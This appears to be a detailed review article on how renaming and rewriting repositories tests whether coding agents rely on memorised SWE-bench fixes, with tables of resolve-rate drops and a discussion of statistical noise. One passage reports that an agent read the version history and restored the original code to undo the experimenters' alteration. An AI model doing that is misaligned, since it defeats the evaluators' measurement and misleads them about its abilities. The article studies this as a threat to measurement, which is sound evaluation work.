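Addition is a simple example of why these conditions are needed. Swapping the order is safe when adding two numbers, but `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings. Since one altered repository can contain thousands of changes, even a rare exception is likely to occur.

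A sampler then produces 20 variants of each task. For each variant, it picks three of the 14 transformations at random and, for each transformation, draws a probability between 0 and 1 of including any given source file. One variant may therefore have a few local changes while another has changes throughout the project. The sampler always includes the files in the gold patch, so the changes affect code that the agent has to work on. Within each included file, it changes 70% of the places where the transformation could apply. It doesn't change the test files. The median task had changes to about 7% of its lines.

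To validate the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one wherever it could be used in three projects: SymPy, the data library xarray, and sqlfluff, which checks database queries. They then ran the full test suites, almost 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before under all 14 transformations.

They didn't repeat the check on each variant. They argue that if every step preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of steps. This is true if each step is strictly equivalent, but the tests show only that the transformations caused no visible problem when applied one at a time in three projects. The tasks come from other projects, and each variant combines several transformations.

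### What the tests miss

Other research suggests that such checks are necessary. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 C and C++ transformations from earlier publications. All were supposed to preserve behaviour, but 23 changed what the code did.

Even established refactoring tools, which restructure code automatically, make mistakes. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) presents 226 reported bugs in such tools for Java. In 185 cases the restructured program no longer compiled, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. Compilation failures may be more common in this collection because users are more likely to notice and report them. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which researchers searched for faults systematically and found 57 bugs that stopped the code from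 compiling and 63 that changed its behaviour.

A missed rename in Java usually stops the program from compiling, so the researcher finds out at once. In Python, the same mistake can go unnoticed until the program reaches the affected line. Python benchmarks therefore depend more on their tests to catch these mistakes.

Those tests have large gaps. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. Every patch had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. They rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks.

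One Django task concerns the password that Django passes to a database program. The gold patch passes the password in an environment variable and converts it to text first, because the Python function that starts the program accepts only text there. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. If a rewriting tool dropped such a conversion, a similar test would accept the altered code as equivalent.

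More tests don't necessarily solve the problem, because a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right. Yu and colleagues found weaknesses in 190 tasks with their first set of new tests. Adding tests for relevant lines that no test had yet run raised the number only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and created tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

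New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their results. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, 206 tasks have weak tests.

These figures describe agents' patches, so they can't be used to estimate how many altered repositories are faulty. A fixed rule that turns a comparison around is also less likely to introduce an error than a language model that rewrites a whole function. But the new tests focus on the code around the fix, where researchers also concentrate their alterations. Running the stronger tests on both the original and the altered copy would therefore check equivalence better than running the original tests alone.

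Weak tests can also hide an effect of memory. An agent might recall the complete fix on the original repository but write only a partial fix on the altered one. If both fixes pass the tests, the resolve rate stays the same.

### Names outside the code

A project's names also appear in text that a renaming tool might overlook. A Django site's settings, for example, identify some of the site's classes with strings such as `"django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend"`. If a tool renamed the class but not the string, the site would fail when it tried to load the class. If the old name remained in the documentation, the program would still work, but the agent could use the name to identify the project.

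CodeCocoon avoids many breakages by leaving names alone when changing them is risky, but the agent might recognise the names it keeps. A more cautious tool is more likely to preserve the task, but also to leave clues that the agent could use to recall a memorised solution.

Even with these exclusions, CodeCocoon missed some uses of renamed methods in repositories with several sub-projects, and the code no longer compiled. Drăgoi had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repair these errors using the list of replacements, and a person checked that the repairs changed only names. The repairs seem to have worked. In the later experiments, the 78 runs that ended with code that didn't compile were spread evenly over the original and altered versions. If renaming had left many errors, the altered versions should have had more of these failures.

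Rewording the issue text can also cause problems. SchrodingerRepo has one model reword the issue and another check that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. But the reworded issue may still leave out names that the fix doesn't strictly require. If the Django username issue no longer mentioned `UsernameValidator`, it would still describe what to fix, but the agent would lose the best search term for finding the relevant code.

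### Faults in the translation

A translation layer avoids missed renames on disk, but it may break some commands. Suppose the agent searches for `Ledg` to find every name that starts that way. The translator may pass the fragment on unchanged because it isn't a complete word on the list of replacements. The search then finds nothing, because the real files contain *Query* instead. A search for `Quer` in the original repository would have worked. A script that lists all classes starting with L could also fail, because it would run on the real names.

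Chen and colleagues don't report how their translator handles such searches, so this fault is possible but unconfirmed. If it were common, it should also lower scores on held-out tasks, where memory of the fix can't help, but GPT-5.4-mini resolved the same share of those tasks with and without the alterations. The researchers acknowledge that the tool mainly supports command-line agents. An agent with a code editor's search and navigation tools would need a translator for each of them, or it might see the original names.

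### Traces in the version history

Agents can read a repository's change history and use it to undo the alteration. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, an agent using the MiniMax M2.5 model was working on qutebrowser, a web browser. It saw in the history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before writing its fix. The run still counted as an attempt on the altered repository, so runs like this make the drop look smaller.

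Agents often detected the alterations when a variant contained many decoys, such as an unused `2024-03-05` string. Mahmud and colleagues therefore limited each type of decoy to five names or strings from the issue and about ten files. This made detection less common but didn't prevent it.

SchrodingerRepo's renaming leaves no such trace because the files on disk don't change. With other tools, researchers could delete the history and present the altered code as the first version. The agent then couldn't restore the original code from the history, but it would also lose the record of when and why each line changed, which programmers often use to track down a bug.

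## Renaming familiar repositories

Chen and colleagues used SchrodingerRepo to measure how much the performance of four models drops when a familiar repository looks different. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT 5.1, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each ran in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold with its default settings and could take at most 250 actions per task.

Three of the models attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under each of the tool's four changes alone (rewording, renaming, reordering and rewriting) and under all four together. To save money, the researchers tested Gemini only with all four changes together, on the 300 tasks where their recall probe found the strongest signs of leakage.

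### Which changes lower the score

With all four changes in place, every model resolved fewer tasks:

| Model | Tasks | Original | All four changes | Drop in points | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 24% |
| GPT 5.1 | 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 25% |

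Chen and colleagues report that all four drops are statistically significant at the 5% level. The next table gives the drop in points for each change alone.

| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT 5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Renaming code and files | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Reordering definitions | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Rewriting code near the fix | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
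| All four | 11.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Renaming reduced every model's performance the most, and it was the only single change with a significant effect on all three. Reordering had a significant effect only on GPT-5.4-mini, and rewriting only on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models' familiarity extends beyond names, because the combined changes lowered scores the most. The result for GPT-5.4-mini fits this argument, as it lost another 4.8 points when the other three changes were added to renaming. But GPT 5.1 lost only one more point, and DeepSeek scored 66.8% both with renaming alone and with all four changes.

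The comparison also favours renaming because it covers the whole repository, while reordering and rewriting affect only the few files that the gold patch changes. The small drops for these two changes therefore don't show that models make little use of a familiar layout, since nearly all of the layout stayed the same. The edits might even have helped the agent, because if they showed up as uncommitted changes, `git status` would have listed the files that needed fixing.

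Chen and colleagues say that each score on an altered repository is an average of three runs. Such an average should correspond to a whole number of solved tasks only about a third of the time, but all 15 altered scores for the three models tested on 500 tasks do. The table may therefore show single runs, which would make the smaller drops less certain.

### Rewording an issue and removing information from it

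Rewording the issue reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that agents don't depend on its exact wording. They may still remember the issue. In the file-naming test by Liang and colleagues, models often named the right file from the issue text alone, and a model that remembers an issue could probably recognise a paraphrase of it. When only the issue changes, the agent also still sees all of Django's real names.

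DeepSeek did work harder on the reworded issues. It took 62 actions per task instead of 46, although its 2.0-point drop was not significant.

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2026), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, found a much larger effect from changing the issue text. The Microsoft researchers used records from a popular chat-based coding assistant to learn how developers phrase requests, then turned formal GitHub issues into similar requests. They concluded that the original issues overstate some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and by about 10–16% on a private Microsoft benchmark in C#. These are relative figures, so they can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' percentage points.

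The two results are compatible, because a developer in a chat window usually writes less than someone who files a formal issue. Suppose the issue in the invented date project reads:

> `parse_date("2024-03-05")` returns 3 May 2024. It should return 5 March.

A reworded version with the same facts might be "I passed 2024-03-05 to `parse_date` expecting 5 March, but got 3 May." A chat request might be "`parse_date` gets 2024-03-05 wrong, fix it", which leaves out both the actual and the expected result. The agent then has to work out what the user wanted, and the hidden test still checks for 5 March.

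Kim, Gwon and colleagues (*RealSWE*, 2026) separately tested the effects of rewording issues and removing information from them. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and sorted the sentences in each issue by the type of information they contained. For bug reports, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, the user's software environment, and anything else. They then rewrote issues in a casual style with all the information intact, or left out one category at a time. Four models attempted each version three times with mini-SWE-agent.

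On bug fixes, the casual style changed the resolve rate by an average of 0.0 points. Leaving out the environment, the reproduction steps and the miscellaneous details together lowered the rate by only 1.8 points. Leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models.

Kim and colleagues point out that *Saving SWE-Bench* changes several properties of the issue at once, so its results can't show which one matters. Their own results make missing information a likely explanation. They also found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contain little more than a problem statement, compared with 7% of the issues in the two benchmarks.

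A drop caused by missing information isn't evidence of memorisation, and Garg and colleagues don't claim it is. They argue that the benchmarks are unrealistic. Memorisation could still partly explain why the effect is larger on public benchmarks, since models are less likely to have seen the private issues. But the private benchmark also differs in its programming language and projects, and possibly in how its issues are written.

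### How agents work in a renamed repository

The altered repositories also made the agents work much longer. The table gives averages per task with all four changes.

| Model | Actions, original | Actions, altered | Input tokens, original | Input tokens, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 66,000 | 234,000 |
| GPT 5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 178,000 | 466,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 1.05 million | 3.70 million |
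| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 | 92.4 | 1.14 million | 2.69 million |

Input tokens grew faster than actions because the model rereads the whole run so far at every step, so each step uses more tokens than the last. Renaming was again the main cause. With renaming alone, DeepSeek already took 98 actions per task and GPT 5.1 took 33.

Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' extra actions into six types: navigating folders, searching, reading files, probing (running small pieces of code to see what happens), editing and testing. The first four types, which they count as exploration, made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, and probing made up only 3.7% of its extra actions. For DeepSeek, probing was the largest type, at 31.4%.

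Chen and colleagues infer from this that the agents could no longer go straight to the fault and had to explore the repository first. The percentages are harder to interpret without the same breakdown for the original runs. If an agent normally spends four fifths of its actions on exploration, a longer run with the same mix of actions would produce the same result. Some of the extra searches could also come from errors in the translation layer.

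The task django__django-11999, for example, concerns a method that Django generates for any field with a fixed list of choices. The method returns the readable label for the current choice, and for a field called `status` it is named `get_status_display()`. A user had written their own version of such a method, and Django overwrote it.

In the original repository, the agent listed the files and then searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/`, which led it to two files. In the first, it saw that Django installs the generated method without checking whether the class already has one. It looked briefly at the second file and then added the missing check. The run took 37 actions.

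In the altered repository, the agent listed the top-level folder and all the Python files, then searched the source and the tests for methods related to display. It found the template for the method names, which was now `render_%s_label`, in a file under `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration files, and built a small example to confirm that this was the behaviour described in the issue. After 217 actions, it submitted the same patch as before.

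The agent evidently didn't need to remember the patch, because it arrived at the same one after a long investigation of unfamiliar code. It was slower to find the right place, though, and less confident that it had found it. Some of the lost speed had come from knowing Django, since the agent had immediately chosen the right folder to search. But the search term came from the issue, and a programmer who had never seen Django could have searched the whole repository for it.

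A slower search can also cause a failure. In this case, the agent solved the task with only 33 actions left before the 250-action limit. DeepSeek averaged almost 100 actions per task on the altered repositories, and some of its runs may have reached the limit. A higher limit would show how many of the lost tasks only needed more actions.

### Answering questions about renamed code

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about code from *SWE-QA*, a benchmark by Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025). It has 48 questions on each of 15 Python projects. Some ask where a feature is implemented, for example, or why the developers chose a certain design. A model scores each answer out of 100 by comparing it with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues used the 144 questions about Conan, Reflex and Streamlink.

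| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 70.35 | 72.97 |
| Rewording | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Renaming | −3.95 | −0.45 |
| Reordering | −1.05 | −0.06 |
| Rewriting | −0.85 | +0.04 |
| All four | −4.64 | −0.55 |

Renaming again had the largest effect, but the effects were smaller, and DeepSeek's score hardly changed. With all four changes, however, DeepSeek took 43% more actions and GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more. Chen and colleagues suggest that reordering and rewriting matter less here because an agent only has to find and understand the code, not edit or test it.

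GPT-5.4-mini's result helps to separate memory of the answers from familiarity with the projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* documentation, the model's knowledge ends in August 2025, a month before SWE-QA came out. The model is therefore very unlikely to have memorised the answers, yet it still lost 4.64 points. It may have lost the benefit of knowing the projects, or it may have found the new names less helpful.

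The choice of projects makes the second explanation more plausible. All three come from SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection, and none is in SWE-bench. Peng and colleagues found that models scored 3.6 points lower on them than on the 12 SWE-bench projects, which they think may be due to less leakage. If models know these projects less well, renaming should lower their scores less. The drops are small, but there is no comparable result for renamed questions about Django or SymPy, so we can't tell whether lower familiarity is the reason. Translation could also have lowered the scores, because the reference answers use the original names and the agents worked with the new ones.

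### How far the results support lost familiarity

Chen and colleagues attribute the drops to lost familiarity. This explanation fits the large effect of renaming, the longer searches, and the absence of a drop for GPT-5.4-mini on held-out tasks. But names also help a newcomer understand what code does, so renaming could hurt even an agent that had never seen the project.

Even if lost familiarity is the right explanation, the scores don't show whether the agents had known the fixes or only the projects, because renaming interferes with both. Gemini's 14.4-point drop, the largest, doesn't settle the question. Gemini attempted only the tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop may be larger because of those tasks or because of the model itself, and it has no results on other tasks for comparison.

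A better test would use the researchers' existing runs of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks. If the models relied on remembered fixes, their scores should fall further on those 300 tasks than on the other 200.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to other agents, because the models' original scores were lower than those in Vals AI's archived SWE-bench results, which use the same 500 tasks and the same scaffold. GPT 5.4 Mini scored 46.8% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 73.0% in Vals AI's, and GPT 5.1 scored 44.6% and 69.8%. DeepSeek scored 72.8% and 88.8%, although Vals AI may have tested a later version of that model.

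The two OpenAI models also used far fewer tokens per task in Chen and colleagues' runs than in Vals AI's. GPT-5.4-mini used fewer than 70,000, compared with 1.76 million, and GPT 5.1 used about 180,000, compared with 1.82 million.

A likely reason for the gap is that both models ran with reasoning turned off, so they wrote no working before choosing each action. Reasoning is off by default for both, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini page and *Using GPT-5.1*. Chen and colleagues used default settings and a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output less random, and GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. The reasoning setting may not account for the whole gap, because Vals AI says it also uses the providers' default settings.

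An agent that stops after 11 actions has little chance to recover if its first search fails. It might do nearly as well on the altered repositories as on the originals if it searched for longer. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that DeepSeek lost less than GPT-5.4-mini because it explores more. But Gemini took even more actions than DeepSeek on the original repositories and had the largest drop, although it was tested on a different selection of tasks.

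The experiment also leaves out the strongest models. Three of the four models tested are small or inexpensive versions, and the fourth, GPT 5.1, ranks 65th of the 88 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%. A stronger model might lose less because it navigates unfamiliar code better, or more because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

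## Rewriting code in place, and telling a small drop from noise

Renaming a whole repository lowered agents' scores by six points or more, but rewriting code in place usually lowers them by only a few. Two identical runs of the same agent can differ by that much, so the assumption that a drop is more than noise matters most for these smaller changes. Researchers had reason to expect larger drops, because small rewrites had easily misled earlier models that worked without tools.

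### Earlier models and single functions

The idea of changing an input in a way that shouldn't matter comes from software testing. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but they know it equals the sine of π − 1.234, so if the program gives two different answers, it has a bug. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reprint of a 1998 technical report, introduced this technique. The equivalent check for a model that reads code is whether it gives the same answer for two programs that behave the same way.

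Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* how badly a model could fail this check. One of their targets was code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its code. Given a method that sorts an array, the model predicted `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% probability. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` instead changed it to `escape`, with 100% probability.

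Attacks like these changed up to 94% of the models' correct predictions. The researchers used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, to search for new names that would mislead it. The 94% therefore measures how often such a search succeeds, and an ordinary renaming would change fewer correct predictions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, used random changes instead, and tested models that write code. In some of the tests, a model received a description of a Python function and the first half of its code, and wrote the rest in a single pass. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model tested, correctly completed 54.9% of the functions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. After changes to the syntax of the first half, such as swapped operands, rewritten loops or a renamed variable, it correctly completed 15.9%. On a similar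 set called MBPP, its score fell from 57.1% to 3.8%.

These are worst-case scores. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved all of the altered versions, of which there were up to 30 (five random versions for each of six syntax changes). A model with a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve all 30 only 21% of the time. The scoring rule could therefore account for much of the fall, and these results aren't comparable with an agent's average drop.

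Single-pass models can also lose accuracy on average. Drăgoi cites an experiment by de Koning and colleagues in which seven models repaired bugs in a single pass. Renaming and restructuring the code lowered their success by 4.1% (GPT-4o) to 16.0% (Llama-3.1).

Unlike these models, an agent misled by a strange variable name can read more of the code, run a test and try again. But its runs are also longer, so chance can affect the outcome more.

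### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

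Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, so identical runs should produce identical text. But rounding on the server can vary slightly from run to run and change which token is picked, and one different token can change everything after it.

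In one Django task, for example, the agent had to make it possible to loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other continued with "Let me check" and searched a whole folder. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

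Researchers can average out this noise with repeated runs, but detecting small differences takes many of them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, two full runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same probability takes nine runs, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

With only one run of each version, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 4 points about once in 20 comparisons. The drops that Chen and colleagues found from renaming exceed 4 points, but their drops of 0.8 to 3.4 points from reordering and rewriting do not. Their agents' scores may have varied either more or less between runs than those of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

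Some newer models still vary considerably. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on 32 web applications, reports three full runs of several models. Claude Opus 4.8's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025, half the smallest gaps between tiers of models, while Claude Fable 5's was only 0.004.

Comparisons on a single task need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time. They estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

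### Twenty variants with one run each

Mahmud and colleagues designed their experiment to account for this noise. They took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, and tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode is more elaborate, with separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and subagents that can take over part of the work.

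The experiment covered 16 configurations, combining two scaffolds, four models and two benchmarks. In each, the agent attempted every task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 altered variants drawn from the random sampler described earlier. This took more than 17,000 runs.

It may seem better to use fewer variants and run the agent several times on each, but the researchers show that this would make the estimate less precise. Let *p* be the probability that the agent resolves a particular variant. Some variants are harder than others, so *p* varies, and the aim is to estimate its average over all the variants that the sampler could produce. The estimate has two sources of error:

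- The researchers may happen to draw easy or hard variants. The variance of *p* between variants, σ², measures this.
- The agent may be lucky or unlucky on a given variant. A single run that succeeds with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and ν is the average of this over all variants.

Suppose there are *N* variants with *K* runs on each, for a total of *R* = *NK* runs. Averaging over the variants divides σ² by *N*, and averaging over all the runs divides ν by *R*. Since *N* = *R*/*K*, the variance of the estimate is:

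Var = σ²/*N* + ν/*R* = (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*

For a fixed total number of runs, the ν term is the same however the researchers divide the runs among variants. The σ² term grows with *K*, because more runs per variant mean fewer variants, so the best choice is *K* = 1.

Suppose that *R* = 20, σ² = 0.02 and ν = 0.15. With one run on each of 20 variants, the variance is (0.02 + 0.15)/20 = 0.0085, and the standard deviation is 9.2 percentage points. With five runs on each of four variants, the variance is (0.10 + 0.15)/20 = 0.0125, and the standard deviation is 11.2 points. The second design would need about 30 runs to be as precise as the first is with 20.

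With these invented values, the agent resolves the task about 78% of the time. If the 20 runs on the original are equally noisy, the drop for this one task has a standard deviation of 13 points. Averaging over 26 such tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 2.6 points. Real tasks are often less noisy, because an agent may solve some of them every time, but an average drop of 2 points would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

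Because the design runs each variant only once, it can't distinguish an unlucky run from an impossible variant. If an agent fails on five of the 20 variants, it might have had a 75% chance of passing each one, or those five might have been impossible. Mahmud and colleagues didn't run the tests on each variant to check that it still worked, so some failures could be due to faulty variants.

### Small drops, mostly in the same direction

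The resolve rate fell by an average of about 2.2 points across the 16 configurations. It fell in 13 of them and rose by less than one point in the other three. In six configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The table gives the averages for the four models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Original resolve rate | Average drop in points |
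|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 |

If the alterations had no effect, about one interval in 20 would still exclude zero. That is 0.8 of the 16, and only half of those would indicate a drop. If the configurations were independent, six or more intervals would exclude zero by chance in about one of 12,000 such experiments. Across all configurations, the resolve rate for a single task also fell more often than it rose, in 144 cases compared with 79. Without an effect, the two numbers should be about equal. A small overall drop therefore seems real.

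Where the drop occurs is much less clear. The largest drop, 6.7 points, was for Opus with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of it, including one where the resolve rate fell by 50 points. On the other 23, the rate fell by about 2.5 points on average. The confidence intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so a different 26 tasks could give a very different result.

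Twenty runs are also too few to identify the sensitive tasks. Of the 432 task-agent combinations, only 14 had an interval that excluded zero. A 5% error rate would produce about 22 by chance, although these intervals are conservative, especially for tasks that the agent almost always solves. The resolve rate sometimes rose sharply. On a task from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, MiniMax with OpenCode had a resolve rate 55 percentage points higher on the altered variants than on the original.

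Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved in their original form, which may have made a drop more likely. Even if rewriting made tasks easier for Opus as often as harder, this selection would favour tasks where the original wording of the code happened to suit Opus, so its score would tend to fall on the variants. This could explain part of its 6.7-point drop, though Opus had the smallest drop of the four models with OpenCode on the same benchmark.

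The models' robustness rankings also changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 with OpenCode, the most of any model. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, and that a result for one combination doesn't predict the result for another.

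Their practical advice is sound, but noise could produce much of this pattern. Even if all four models were equally robust, their measured drops would differ by a few points, and their order would change from one scaffold to the next. Qwen's 5.3-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it stands out partly because it is one of the largest among many possible comparisons. The half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the simpler scaffold is more robust, and on SWE-bench Pro that scaffold produced the largest single drop.

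The effect on cost was more consistent. Even among runs that solved the task, the altered variants cost 4.0–22.9% more in all eight configurations on SWE-bench Verified, and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose by 8.8–12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent.

Agents mostly spent more per step instead of taking many more steps. With mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, Opus took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much at each one. Some of the extra cost arises because the alterations add code, which gives the agent more text to read. A higher cost therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent could no longer rely on its memory.

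Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 of the runs in detail and found failures that memory doesn't explain. In a run on pytest, a testing tool, one of the project's tests failed after Kimi made its change. The code involved contained a text string that the alteration had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string rather than to its own edit, and submitted an incorrect patch.

### No significant drop in two Java projects

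Drăgoi tested Claude Code on 25 Java tasks and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 24 of them. Eighteen of the 25 tasks came from Yasson, a library that converts Java objects to the JSON data format and back, and seven came from Google's library for its cloud storage service. The agents worked on the original code and on three altered versions made with CodeCocoon and an existing restructuring tool. The first version had new names, the second also had restructured loops and conditions, and the third also had its methods in a new order. Each agent attempted each version ten times.

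The score was the share of required tests that passed, averaged over the tasks, and not the resolve rate.

| Version | Claude Code | Change in points | Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.67 | | 87.55 | |
| Renamed | 92.28 | +2.6 | 87.23 | −0.3 |
| Renamed and restructured | 91.25 | +1.6 | 88.80 | +1.3 |
| Renamed, restructured and reordered | 91.78 | +2.1 | 87.68 | +0.1 |

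None of the score changes was significant in a test that compares the versions task by task. They were also smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same task on the same version, which had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

Claude Code scored higher on the altered versions mainly because fewer of its runs produced code that didn't compile, which scored zero. Its code failed to compile in 4.1% of runs on the original and 1.6–2.8% on the altered versions. Among runs that compiled, its average score on every altered version was within 0.16 points of its average on the original.

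In a separate test of only how the four versions rank within each task, the fully altered version ranked significantly above the original for Claude Code. Drăgoi suggests that the agent explored unfamiliar code more thoroughly and so saw more of the relevant code. Claude Code did read 15.7% more lines in that version, but this figure comes from only 13 tasks with usable logs. A few extra compilation failures on the original could also have changed the rankings.

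### Showing that two scores are equivalent

When the difference between two scores isn't significant, the true scores may still differ, because noisy data can be compatible with both no difference and a real one. With only two runs of each version of a single task, for example, even a large drop would almost never be significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. In practice, the confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin. Here are three invented results with a margin of 2.5 points:

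| Interval for the drop, in points | Significant drop? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 6 | No | Not shown |
| −1 to 2 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 to 2 | Yes | Yes |

The interval in the top row includes both zero and a drop of 6 points, so the experiment is inconclusive. The drop in the bottom row is real but too small to matter.

Drăgoi applied this test to each task with a margin of 2.5 points. It showed equivalence for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The results for the remaining tasks were inconclusive, showing neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

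The test confirmed equivalence mainly on tasks where the agent's scores hardly varied. With ten runs of each version, even when both averages are identical, the interval can fit inside the margin only if the scores have a standard deviation below about 3.2 points. The inconclusive tasks are probably those where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and on such tasks an alteration could change the scores most.

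The 2.5-point margin is hard to justify. Drăgoi chose it because it is smaller than either agent's run-to-run variation, but a difference of that size could still matter.

The score makes this problem worse. Most of the tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, and many of these may pass whether or not the agent fixes the bug. Suppose a task has 200 tests and only two depend on the fix. An agent that always fixes the bug scores 100, and an agent that never fixes it but breaks nothing scores 99. If altering the code made the first agent perform like the second, its resolve rate would fall from 100% to 0%, but the equivalence test would count the two versions as the same. Reporting the resolve rate for the same runs would show whether this happened.

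More runs would narrow the intervals, but they would be expensive. The agents' runs in this experiment cost about $1,200, and the whole experiment took more than 570 hours of computing time, mostly to build the projects and run their tests. Drăgoi concludes that the agents are robust in practice, but describes this as an observation rather than a proof.

### What an unchanged score leaves open

Even a precise result of no drop wouldn't show that an agent had worked without memory. The models may have known little about the repository to begin with, since Yasson and the storage library are much less famous than Django. If the models hadn't memorised the code, rewriting it couldn't lower their scores by making that memory useless. A recall test like the one by Liang and colleagues, in which models name the faulty file from the issue text alone, would show whether the models remembered the repository.

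Agents may also still be able to use what they remember after the code is altered. Mahmud and colleagues' transformations rename some local variables but keep the names of existing functions, classes and files. An agent that remembers where Django checks usernames can still go directly to `validators.py`, and the remembered fix will often still work there. This may be one reason why rewriting in place lowers agents' performance less than renaming the whole repository does. CodeCocoon's renaming goes further, but may also leave enough of the original for an agent to recognise the project.

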